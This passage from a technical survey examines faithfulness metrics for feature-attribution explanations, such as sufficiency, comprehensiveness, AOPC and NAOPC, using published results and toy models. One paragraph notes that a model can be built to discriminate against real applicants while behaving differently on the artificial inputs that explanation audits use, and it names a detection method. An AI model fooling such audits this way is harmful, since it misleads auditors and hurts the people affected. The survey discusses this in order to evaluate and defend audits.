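| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
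|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.271 | 0.822 | 0.753 |
| Anchors | 0.119 | 0.310 | 0.557 | 0.489 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.438 | 0.329 | 0.340 | 0.432 |

Anchors has better sufficiency than LIME on ordinary models but worse sufficiency after masked training. Scores for the best search methods were also generally worse after masked training. Hase and colleagues think the ordinary models made the test too easy, because a set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1 is easier to find when the inputs are unlike its training data.

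But the two columns describe different models. Each model's outputs had their own explanations, so the change in scores could reflect a fairer test, a change in how the model processes text, or both. If a bank has already refused a loan using an ordinary model, scores from a retrained version describe a model that the bank didn't use for that decision. Hase and colleagues' suggestion to deploy the retrained model and accept the small loss of accuracy is a good one for anyone who hasn't yet put a model into use, but it doesn't help with an audit of decisions already made.

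Bassan and colleagues argue that random masking gives no guidance on which features to hide or how many, and that it may hide the critical ones. A positive review with 95% of its words masked may contain no evidence of its sentiment, yet the model is still trained to label it positive. Their method instead trains a network to output a sufficient set of features along with each prediction. During training, the network is given its chosen features with the rest masked, and the loss penalises changed predictions and large sets. The network therefore learns from the masked inputs that matter for its explanations, but this method too requires a new model.

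Sridhar and colleagues avoid retraining by leaving the network frozen and adding a small linear correction to its outputs. They fit the correction so that the result on a masked input matches the network's prediction on the full one. On brain scans, explanations from LIME and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, had better sufficiency with the correction than without it. Some of that improvement follows from the fitting, because sufficiency measures how well a model keeps its original prediction when features are missing, and they fitted the correction to preserve that prediction. The scores also describe the corrected network, which is close but not identical to the model being explained.

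### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Other researchers leave the explained model unchanged and change its input instead. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out that filling a removed area with a fixed colour leaves its outline visible, and that the outline can reveal the class. They trained a network on only the outlines of the removed areas in images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For one attribution method, the network's accuracy reached almost 80%, against 85% for a network given the full images. The leak matters most in tests such as ROAR, which retrain a separate model on the reduced images, because that model can learn to classify images by the outlines. The explained model has not been trained on the outlines, but the flat patches are still unnatural input for it.

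ROAD (Remove and Debias) estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. If the side neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their smoothness.

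Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour and did not retrain the classifier, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.01, so they were practically unrelated. With ROAD the correlation was 0.58. ROAD's rankings also agreed closely with those from retraining on images filled in the same way, with correlations of 0.84 for most important first and 0.94 for least important first. ROAD took about 1% of the time that ROAR needed.

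Agreement between rankings shows that the test is more consistent, but two rankings can agree and both be wrong. A correlation of 0.58 also leaves plenty of disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding important ones. As with blur, the classifier may lose little evidence when the filled area lies inside an even patch of fur or sky, because the neighbouring pixels can restore much of what the researcher removed. Large gaps have the opposite problem, because averaging across them produces a smooth area that few photographs contain.

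### Painting in the runner-up class

Cohen and colleagues fill the gap with realistic content from an image generator, Stable Diffusion. Their test, stratified inpainting, erases the patches that the explanation marks as most important and has the generator repaint them, using the name of the classifier's second-ranked class as the prompt. If a network classifies a picture as a cat, with "dog" in second place, the generator is prompted to paint a dog over the important patches. The explanation gets credit only if the classification then changes to "dog". A change to an unrelated class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", which Cohen and colleagues observed with the older operators, does not count.

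A successful change doesn't always get full credit, because the researchers also compute a new explanation for the altered image and check how much of it falls on the repainted patches or on areas that already supported the second class. They repeat the test for 10% to 50% of the image. Above 50%, the generator often just adds another object.

Inpainting separated real methods from random maps by 0.69 on AlexNet and 0.55 on VGG, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for mean-colour filling on the same scale. It also changed the ranking on the convolutional networks, where the older tests put SmoothGrad first and inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had done well because its scattered maps produced strange images. The difference could also come from the generator, which works poorly on isolated pixels. They had to group pixels into patches because of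 this, and even then compact maps may give the generator more room to paint a convincing object.

Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of maps that their inpainting test and an older test ranked in opposite order. The participants overwhelmingly chose the map that inpainting had ranked first. This result is evidence only that the explanations ranked first by inpainting are plausible, since the participants could see which map looked sensible but not what the network had relied on. Cohen and colleagues take it as support for the explanations' faithfulness as well.

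Unlike deletion, which measures the effect of removing evidence, inpainting measures whether new evidence for a rival class, placed in the same spot, can overturn the prediction. A large enough object from the rival class, such as a dog, might do that almost anywhere in the picture. The test is also slow, applies only to the top prediction, and needs a second class that the generator can draw. For ResNet and VGG, 661 ImageNet classes met that condition.

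### Removing part of a word

Some text researchers remove only part of each word's representation. Ordinary sufficiency keeps or drops whole words, so two explanations that select the same words get the same score even if they rank those words differently. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) replaces this with soft erasure, which randomly sets to zero some of the numbers that represent each word inside the network. In soft sufficiency, each number is kept with a probability equal to the word's importance score. If "wonderful" has a score of 0.9, about nine tenths of its numbers are kept. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the probability, so about one tenth are kept.

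Zhao and Aletras tested the scores by counting how often each one rated a real attribution above a random one for the same text. Over five attribution methods and four datasets, soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, against 39.4% for the ordinary version. The figures for sufficiency were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft scores therefore still rated the real attribution higher only about half the time. Soft comprehensiveness also did worse than the ordinary version on the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, as did soft sufficiency on AG news articles. They expect soft erasure to keep inputs closer to the training data, but a word with half the numbers in its embedding missing doesn't occur in ordinary text either.

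Soft erasure also keeps more of the input when an attribution gives every word a high score than when it singles out a few words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect on language models that generate text one token at a time. They used a later version of the soft scores, which keeps or blanks each word's entire vector and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

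On film reviews with the model Llama, random scores kept an expected 80 words per text, while most established attribution methods kept 17 to 21. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, higher than any of the six established methods compared, the best of which reached 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every explanation keep the same expected share of the text. It raises all of an explanation's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target. Suppose two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41, and the target is 0.5. Taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5 and leave the words in the same order. They repeat the measurement for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

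With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models Huang and Chan tested, Llama and Mistral. But on one model, random scores had an average comprehensiveness of 0.779, higher than three of the eight real methods, including attention weights at 0.768. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, though Huang and Chan acknowledge that its design suits soft scores better than tests that depend on a few top-ranked words.

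The attribution methods generally beat random scores only when more than half of the text was kept. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or because the attributions rank the wrong words highest. They also note that even when the amount of text is equalised, text with blanked-out words may still differ from any input the models ordinarily receive.

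## Why scores from two models cannot be compared directly

When researchers rank models by AOPC, they score each model's explanations using that model's own output. A gap between two models' scores may therefore come from the explanations or from how much each model's output changes when part of the input is missing.

### AOPC as a sign of a well-trained network

In the paper that introduced AOPC, Samek and colleagues compared scores from one network at successive stages of its training on CIFAR-10. The AOPC of its heatmaps was correlated with its performance. They suggest that a well-trained network captures the relevant structures in an image, which makes its heatmaps meaningful, while a poorly trained one relies on global image statistics. If so, AOPC could help judge a network without labelled test images, because the calculation uses only the class the network predicts. They limit the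 idea to networks with the same layout of layers and leave a thorough study to future research.

The rise in AOPC may also have a simpler explanation. A barely trained network gives nearly the same output for every image, so overwriting regions can't lower its score much in any order. As training makes the outputs differ more between images, the score can drop further, and AOPC can rise even if the heatmaps rank the regions no better. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

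Carton and colleagues scored the same human-marked rationales after each pass of RoBERTa through its training data, so any change in the scores came from the model. Accuracy settled after the first pass, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness continued to fluctuate, most visibly for sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different times. Most of these changes were mild, but Carton and colleagues warn that they could decide a close comparison between two models.

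### Four toy models

Edin and colleagues show the problem with models small enough to work out by hand. The first two are weighted sums of four features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when removed. With all four features present, both models output 1. The correct explanation is known in this case, because each weight is exactly what its feature contributes to the output.

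For f₁, the correct attribution ranks x₄ first, then x₂, x₁ and x₃. When the features are removed in that order, the output drops by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. In the reverse order the drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, so sufficiency is 0.50. For f₂, the correct attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0.35. Both attributions are correct, yet f₂ scores better on both metrics. Most of its output depends on x₃, so removing x₃ causes most of the drop, while the output of f₁ falls more gradually.

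The difference is large enough that a flawed attribution for one model can score higher than a perfect attribution for the other. If an attribution for f₂ swaps the model's two most important features, the drops become 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and comprehensiveness falls to 0.775. That is still higher than the 0.75 of the perfect attribution for f₁.

The other two models combine features in pairs:

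f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

In f₃, a pair of features counts if either one is present, as when a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful". In f₄, a pair counts only if both features are present, as with "not" and "bad". The weights no longer give each feature's contribution, so Edin and colleagues removed the features in every possible order and recorded the highest and lowest AOPC. The highest is the best comprehensiveness any attribution could achieve, and the lowest is the best sufficiency.

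| Model | Order of removal | Drop after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (many features) | Highest AOPC | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| f₁ | Lowest AOPC | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| f₂ (one main feature) | Highest AOPC | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| f₂ | Lowest AOPC | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| f₃ (OR) | Highest AOPC | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
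| f₃ | Lowest AOPC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
| f₄ (AND) | Highest AOPC | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| f₄ | Lowest AOPC | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The first removal doesn't change the output of f₃, since the other feature of the pair is still there, but it always lowers the output of f₄. As a result, even the worst order for f₄ has a higher AOPC (0.65) than the best order for f₃ (0.60). A ranking by comprehensiveness will put f₄ first and a ranking by sufficiency will put f₃ first, whatever explanations the two models receive.

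### Dividing by the null difference

Carton and colleagues had proposed a partial remedy four years earlier. They measure how much the model's output changes between the full input and an empty one, and call this the null difference. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted class on the full text, as before, and m(empty) is its probability on an empty text, then

null difference = max(0, m(x) − m(empty))

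normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalized sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

S is sufficiency on their reversed scale, where higher is better, and S₀ is the sufficiency of an empty rationale. Since 1 − S₀ equals the null difference, normalized sufficiency is 1 minus the ratio of the rationale's drop to the null difference. They clip both scores to between 0 and 1.

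In the earlier worked example, the classifier gave "The film was truly wonderful" a probability of 0.90 and an empty sentence 0.40, so the null difference is 0.50. Keeping only "wonderful" lowered the probability by 0.10, which gives a normalized sufficiency of 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8. Removing only that word lowered the probability by 0.40, which gives a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. On both tests, the word accounts for four-fifths of the whole text's effect on the prediction.

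Normalization matters most when a model has a strong default. Carton and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia predicts "no attack" when it receives an empty text. Annotators marked only the attacks, so the rationales for harmless comments are empty or nearly empty. Because of the classifier's default, the empty rationale for the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." had a sufficiency of 0.971 out of 1. The null difference, which is the drop for an empty text, is 0.029. The drop for the rationale is the same, so normalized sufficiency is 0. Across the dataset, rationales for harmless comments had higher sufficiency than rationales for attacks before normalization, and much lower sufficiency after it.

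The same correction eliminated a gap between classes on FEVER, where removing the evidence had affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. A similar gap remained on the film reviews and on MultiRC, so the model's default can't fully explain the gap there.

Dividing by a small null difference makes the normalized score sensitive to small changes in the model's output. If the null difference is 0.03, a change of 0.01 in the output moves the score by a third of the scale. In an appendix, Carton and colleagues report very high normalized scores for a low-confidence logistic regression model on short film reviews.

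A more basic limitation is that the null difference describes only the end of the perturbation curve. All four toy models output 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one, so each has a null difference of 1, and dividing by it leaves the scores unchanged. The perfect attributions for f₁ and f₂ still score 0.75 and 0.90.

Nonetheless, Zhao and Aletras later adopted the null difference as a fairer basis for comparisons across models and tasks. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used it for the same purpose, then divided each result by the score of random attributions. This division doesn't make f₁ and f₂ comparable either. A random order has an average AOPC of 0.625 on both models, so the ratios for comprehensiveness are 1.20 and 1.44, and f₂ still appears to have the better explanation.

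A random baseline is more useful when the model stays the same and the data change. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one collection of reviews and explained its predictions on others. They expected explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar data, but the scores often improved, even with null-difference normalization. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the attribution method DeepLift scored 0.16 for comprehensiveness on other Yelp reviews, 0.21 on the film reviews in SST and 0.23 on those in IMDB. Random attributions scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19 on the same collections. DeepLift's lead over random was 0.04 each time, so the apparent improvement came entirely from a change in how the model's predictions shifted when words were removed. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend judging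 a method by how far it exceeds the random baseline.

### Rescaling by the best and worst orders

Normalized AOPC (NAOPC), proposed by Edin and colleagues, uses the whole range that a model allows for a given input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

This is the form in the paper's algorithm. The numbered equation in the text instead subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which must be a slip because it would produce scores between −1 and 0. With the algorithm's version, the best possible scores are 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

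The perfect attributions for f₁ and f₂ now both score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency. The attribution for f₂ with its top two features in the wrong order scores (0.775 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.77, so it no longer scores higher than the perfect attribution for f₁.

The two limits are hard to compute because the exact version of NAOPC tries every order of the features, and N features have N! orders. Four features have 24 orders, but twelve have about 479 million. Storing the model's output for every subset of features would reduce the work for twelve features to 4,096 model runs, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so this too is impractical for a text of ordinary length.

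For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search. To find the upper limit, the program first removes each feature on its own and keeps the B orders with the largest drops, where B is the beam size. It extends each of these orders with each remaining feature in turn, adds the new drop to the running total, and keeps the B orders with the largest totals. It continues until no features remain, then repeats the search for the lower limit, keeping the smallest totals. To choose B, they start at 1 and keep doubling until the limits are stable for two rounds in a row.

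Finding the limits by beam search takes about B × N² runs of the model, where B is the beam size and N is the number of features, whereas plain AOPC takes N. With a beam size of 5, one text of a hundred features took around a minute for BERT on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. Texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each, so a thousand of them would take about a week on one processor. The limits don't depend on the explanation, so researchers can reuse them for every attribution method they test on the same model and texts.

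A small beam can also miss the true limits. With a beam size of 1 on f₃, every first removal causes a drop of 0, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the search removes x₃ first, the best next step is x₄, and it ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of the true 0.60, so a good attribution would score more than 1.

Something similar may have happened with AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. A beam of 5 was enough for the other datasets, but AG-News needed a beam of 1,000, although its texts are shorter than the Yelp reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the models' outputs change only when several words are removed together, but they haven't confirmed this. For a text of 37 features, a beam of 1,000 requires about 1.4 million model runs, compared with 37 for the raw score.

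### How far normalization changes the rankings

Edin and colleagues tested twelve publicly available language models, based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, with eight attribution methods. They first computed the exact limits of comprehensiveness for 339 very short Yelp reviews. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second.

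They then compared raw and normalized rankings on longer texts from five datasets. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if normalization leaves the order unchanged, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if normalization reverses the order.

| Dataset | Ranking models: comprehensiveness | Ranking models: sufficiency | Ranking attribution methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking attribution methods: sufficiency |
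|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changed the order of the models more than the order of the attribution methods. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across all the datasets, but for sufficiency on SNLI, the order of the methods changed (0.86) and the order of the models didn't (1.0). Only three of the twelve models were trained for SNLI, and the order of three models can easily stay the same by chance, so this exception doesn't show that raw scores can be compared between models on that task.

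The size of the effect also depends on the metric. On the three review datasets, raw and normalized comprehensiveness ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. The rankings by sufficiency were much less stable. A published comparison that used comprehensiveness on long reviews may therefore still be valid after normalization, but one that used sufficiency is less likely to be.

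Normalization made more difference on short texts. Edin and colleagues think this is because a model uses only a few of the words in a long review, whereas almost every removal from a five-word review affects the model's output. Once those few words are gone from a long review, further removals change nothing, and averaging over hundreds of such steps pushes every model's comprehensiveness towards 1 and its sufficiency towards 0.

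For a single prediction, NAOPC can't change which of two explanations scores better, because it shifts and rescales both scores by the same amounts. The methods' rankings in the table could still change, because they average over many texts and normalization gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores. Shanklin and colleagues' framework also treats a faithfulness criterion as unchanged when it is multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, even if both numbers depend on the model and the input. That is enough to rank explanations of one prediction, but it doesn't establish how a score for one model relates to a score for another.

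### The eleven earlier studies

Of the eleven studies that Edin and colleagues call into question, five propose training strategies meant to make models more interpretable, two use explanations to train models, one designs a model that explains itself, and three examine explanations in different settings. The eleven include Hase and colleagues' comparison of ordinary models with models trained on masked text. The changes they reported after masked training may therefore partly reflect a change in the range of scores a model can reach.

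Edin and colleagues show that comparisons of this type can mislead, but they did not recompute the results of these studies, and some of the conclusions may well be correct. The criticism also applies to some of the eleven studies more than others. Chrysostomou and Aletras, whose study is one of the eleven, already used null-difference normalization, compared each model with itself on different data, and warned readers that the higher scores were misleading. Their study is still somewhat vulnerable because the limits vary with the input as well as the model.

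### Whether using fewer features should count in a model's favour

NAOPC treats f₂'s advantage over f₁ as an error to remove, but someone choosing a model might disagree. Suppose a bank can give an applicant only one reason for a refusal. The top feature accounts for 70% of f₂'s output but only 40% of f₁'s, so a one-feature explanation leaves out more for f₁, and the raw score reflects that.

Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable, but argue that researchers should measure it separately, using entropy. Entropy is low when one feature has most of the importance and high when the importance is evenly spread. The correct attributions have an entropy of 1.85 bits for f₁ and 1.16 bits for f₂, compared with 2 bits for four equal weights. With both entropy and NAOPC reported, the bank can see that both attributions are accurate and that f₂ is easier to summarise.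 A raw score of 0.75 could come from an accurate attribution of a complicated model or a poor attribution of a simple one.

Separating the model's effect on the score from the explanation's works less well when the rationale has a fixed length, because the explanation then has to leave something out. A study of how well three words can convey a model's decision can reasonably use the raw drop, as long as it reports the result as a property of the model and the explanation together.

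### What the rescaling leaves uncorrected

NAOPC puts every model on the same scale, but equally good explanations can still get different scores, as the OR and AND models show. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, is a feature's average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. For both f₃ and f₄, the Shapley values are 0.35 each for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 each for x₃ and x₄. The table shows how this attribution scores on the two models.

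| Model | Raw comprehensiveness | Normalized comprehensiveness (1 is best) | Raw sufficiency | Normalized sufficiency (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₃ (OR) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| f₄ (AND) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The attribution is perfect on comprehensiveness for f₃ and on sufficiency for f₄, but it falls short on the other metric for each model. For f₃, no order is perfect on both metrics, because an order that reaches the highest AOPC has to remove x₁ and x₂ before any other feature, and the reverse of such an order does not reach the lowest AOPC. NAOPC compares each score with the best order for that metric alone, and a single attribution may be unable to match both. Normalization also moves f₃ ahead of f₄ on comprehensiveness, although the attribution and the method that produced it are the same.

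Scores for real models also differ after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, the best attribution method, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. All eight methods did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that this is because many attribution methods assume features act independently, and the RoBERTa model may violate that assumption more than the BERT model does. If they are right, the gap is a real difference in how well current methods explain the two models, which a comparison should detect. But the toy example shows that a gap could also come from the way a model combines its features.

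The perturbation operator can also produce a gap. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with its end-of-text token. On SNLI, its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were similar, as if the order in which words were replaced hardly mattered. They suspect that putting end-of-text tokens in the middle of a sentence quickly makes the input unlike anything GPT-2 was trained to process. Rescaling can't fix this, because the search for the limits uses the same altered inputs. It may even make the problem worse, since a search for the largest drop will favour any combination of masks that happens to disrupt the model.

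*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) would rule out such comparisons by definition. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the attribution predicts the effects of a given set of alterations and the model was trained on alterations of that kind. A removal test is therefore valid for a model trained on masked text but not for an otherwise similar model trained without masks. Most models in published comparisons would not meet this requirement.

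In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object to any score that depends on unrealistic inputs. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions. Two such models may behave identically on real data but differently on altered data, in which case a removal test will give them different scores. Someone can exploit this by building a model that makes discriminatory predictions for real applicants but not for the artificial inputs that explanation methods use. Rawal and colleagues want scores to differ when the models' decision-making differs on real data, but not when only their behaviour on artificial inputs differs. NAOPC doesn't meet the second requirement, because its limits come from artificial inputs.

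Their alternative, AXE, uses similar cases in the dataset to check how well the top-ranked features alone predict the model's output. It detected every case of this deception in their tests. But because AXE never alters an input, it can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely varies with that feature.

### Equally accurate models and retrained models

Researchers continue to compare models by their raw scores. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and used SHAP to explain the 16 whose error was within 15% of the best. All 16 were boosting models, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The paper's version of AOPC, the area between the two perturbation curves (larger is better), ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across these models. On a second task, predicting red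 wine quality, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.36 across 27 models.

The AOPC figures are poor evidence for selecting models with trustworthy explanations, which is the use Spieker and colleagues propose for their tests. Perfect attributions for f₁ and f₂ would score 0.25 and 0.55 on the same measure, so a spread of 0.15 among the housing models could easily arise even if their explanations were equally good. Likewise, the lower scores for wine may reflect models that spread their reliance over more features, although Spieker and colleagues attribute them to a harder explanation task, with eleven correlated chemical measurements.

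Another test by Spieker and colleagues avoids the problem of scale by checking whether differences between explanations match differences between models. On the housing data, SHAP named different top features in about 10% of the comparisons between two models. If those explanations were right, each model should have reacted more strongly than the other to changes in its own top feature, but in 76% of these cases that did not happen. They conclude that differences between the explanations of equally accurate models often come from the explanation method.

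Training that deliberately changes a model's explanations makes comparisons even harder. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a network to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. They also trained the second version to make its heatmap for a flipped or cropped scan match the original scan's heatmap, flipped or cropped in the same way. With this extra training goal, the most highlighted point fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. They then scored each network's heatmaps using that same network.

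| Test | Ordinary training | Training with the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The second network does better on insertion, the first does better on deletion, and they tie on the third test. The differences are no larger than the variation between the five patient groups on which Akter and colleagues repeated the experiment. They conclude that heatmaps can move closer to the tumour without becoming more faithful.

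Another possible explanation for the 0.05 rise in both areas is that the second network gave its predicted class a higher probability on incomplete scans, whatever the heatmap. For meningioma, one of the three tumour types, both areas fell (insertion from 0.96 to 0.90, deletion from 0.69 to 0.41), which would also fit a change in the probabilities the network gives on incomplete scans. Scoring a random order on each network would help show how much of the change is unrelated to the heatmaps.

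The same ambiguity affects *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, which removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and scored their explanations on eight datasets. It reports that explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. The comparison uses raw scores, although two of the paper's four authors also worked on NAOPC. The results for the language model Mistral on BoolQ, with LIME explanations, illustrate this problem.

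| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.836 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| 12 | 0.772 | 0.195 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 0.501 | −0.003 | 0.053 |

With 16 layers removed, comprehensiveness is much worse and sufficiency is better. Accuracy on these yes-or-no questions has fallen to about chance. When a model's output hardly depends on the text, removing or keeping any set of words causes drops close to zero, so both scores shrink. The paper acknowledges that lower confidence may explain part of the decline. It also finds that the explanations' agreement with human annotators stayed fairly stable, probably because the word rankings changed little. This makes it more likely that much of the change in the scores came from how the models responded to missing text.

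Checking null differences would have required only one extra run per text. Full normalization would have required far more computation, because beam search would have had to find new limits for every text each time a layer was removed. The experiments had already taken more than 6,000 hours of processor time with only 200 texts per dataset.

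## Scoring with a classifier other than the one explained

A researcher can compute sufficiency, comprehensiveness or AOPC with any classifier that accepts the input, and sometimes has to use one other than the explained model. When people mark the passages that justify a diagnosis or a film rating, no model produced the explanation, so the researcher has to choose one to score it. A company may also sell access to a model that returns only labels, not the probabilities these metrics need. Researchers can still count how often the label changes, but that discards most of the information.

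Raw scores from two models are on different scales. Scoring both sets of explanations with one outside classifier puts them on the same scale, but the scores then measure how that classifier responds to the selected words. The explained models may respond quite differently, so the comparison may still be unfair.

### When the ranking reverses

In this invented example, a hospital's model M reads X-ray reports. One report contains the scanner tag "portable" and the word "consolidation", which means lung tissue filled with fluid. M gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90. Like the networks Zech and colleagues warned about, M has learned to rely on the tag, because portable scanners are used for the sickest patients. An outside classifier G, trained at a hospital whose reports have no such tags, gives pneumonia a probability of 0.92.

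| | Explained model M | Outside classifier G |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the full report | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Probability on "portable" alone | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Probability on "consolidation" alone | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Sufficiency of "portable" (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Sufficiency of "consolidation" (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.07 |

With M as the reference classifier, "portable" is an almost perfect rationale and "consolidation" a poor one. With G, the ranking reverses, because M's outputs measure what M uses, while G's measure how strongly the words support the diagnosis under G. An auditor who relied on G would approve the explanation that hides M's fault and reject the one that exposes it. Normalization doesn't change G's ranking, because it divides both scores by the same null difference.

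The example also shows the problem with using the same classifier to score explanations of different models. Suppose a second model, N, relies on "consolidation", and each model comes with an accurate explanation. When G is the scorer, M's explanation has a sufficiency of 0.57 and N's has 0.07, although both are faithful. The gap suggests that N uses the same evidence as G, which may be a good reason to choose N, but it does not reflect the quality of the explanations.

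G's scores depend on which hospital's reports it was trained on. A classifier trained on the first hospital's reports might well have learned the same shortcut as M, and would then have favoured "portable" too. An explained model and an outside scorer may agree only because they learned from the same data.

### Human rationales under four classifiers

The most direct test of how much the scorer matters comes from Carton and colleagues, who scored human-marked rationales from six datasets with four classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM (an older neural network that reads a text word by word) and RoBERTa. Each classifier scored the same rationales, so any difference in the scores came from the classifiers.

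Sufficiency was worse with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or the random forest on five of the six datasets. Comprehensiveness was better with RoBERTa, ranging from about 0.3 to 0.5, and very low with the two simpler models. A researcher who used only logistic regression would conclude that the annotators had marked enough evidence to support the label, but that removing it hardly changed the classifier's prediction. One who used only RoBERTa would find the same passages less sufficient but more comprehensive.

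Much of this probably comes from differences in the models' confidence. On short film reviews, the logistic regression model often gave its predicted class a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7. If a two-class model starts at 0.6, the probability can fall by only 0.1 before both classes are equally likely, so almost any rationale will seem sufficient and almost none comprehensive. The probability can fall much further if it starts at 0.99. Carton and colleagues found that normalizing by the null difference corrected the weaker models' apparent advantage on sufficiency.

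Another cause, besides confidence, is that a classifier can fail to use evidence that people find obvious. One item in e-SNLI pairs a sentence about a man who sits on a couch with the claim that he is "laying down" on it. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which are all a person needs to see that the sentences conflict. When the classifier was given only those two words, its probability for its original prediction fell by 0.998. Carton and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifier not having learned the rule a person would apply. It may also have fallen partly because a two-word input is unlike anything in the training data.

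The scores also didn't match the instructions given to the annotators. Nobody had asked the annotators of the long film reviews to mark all the evidence, so their rationales should have been incomplete. But with RoBERTa, these rationales had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the six datasets.

### Classifiers trained only on rationales

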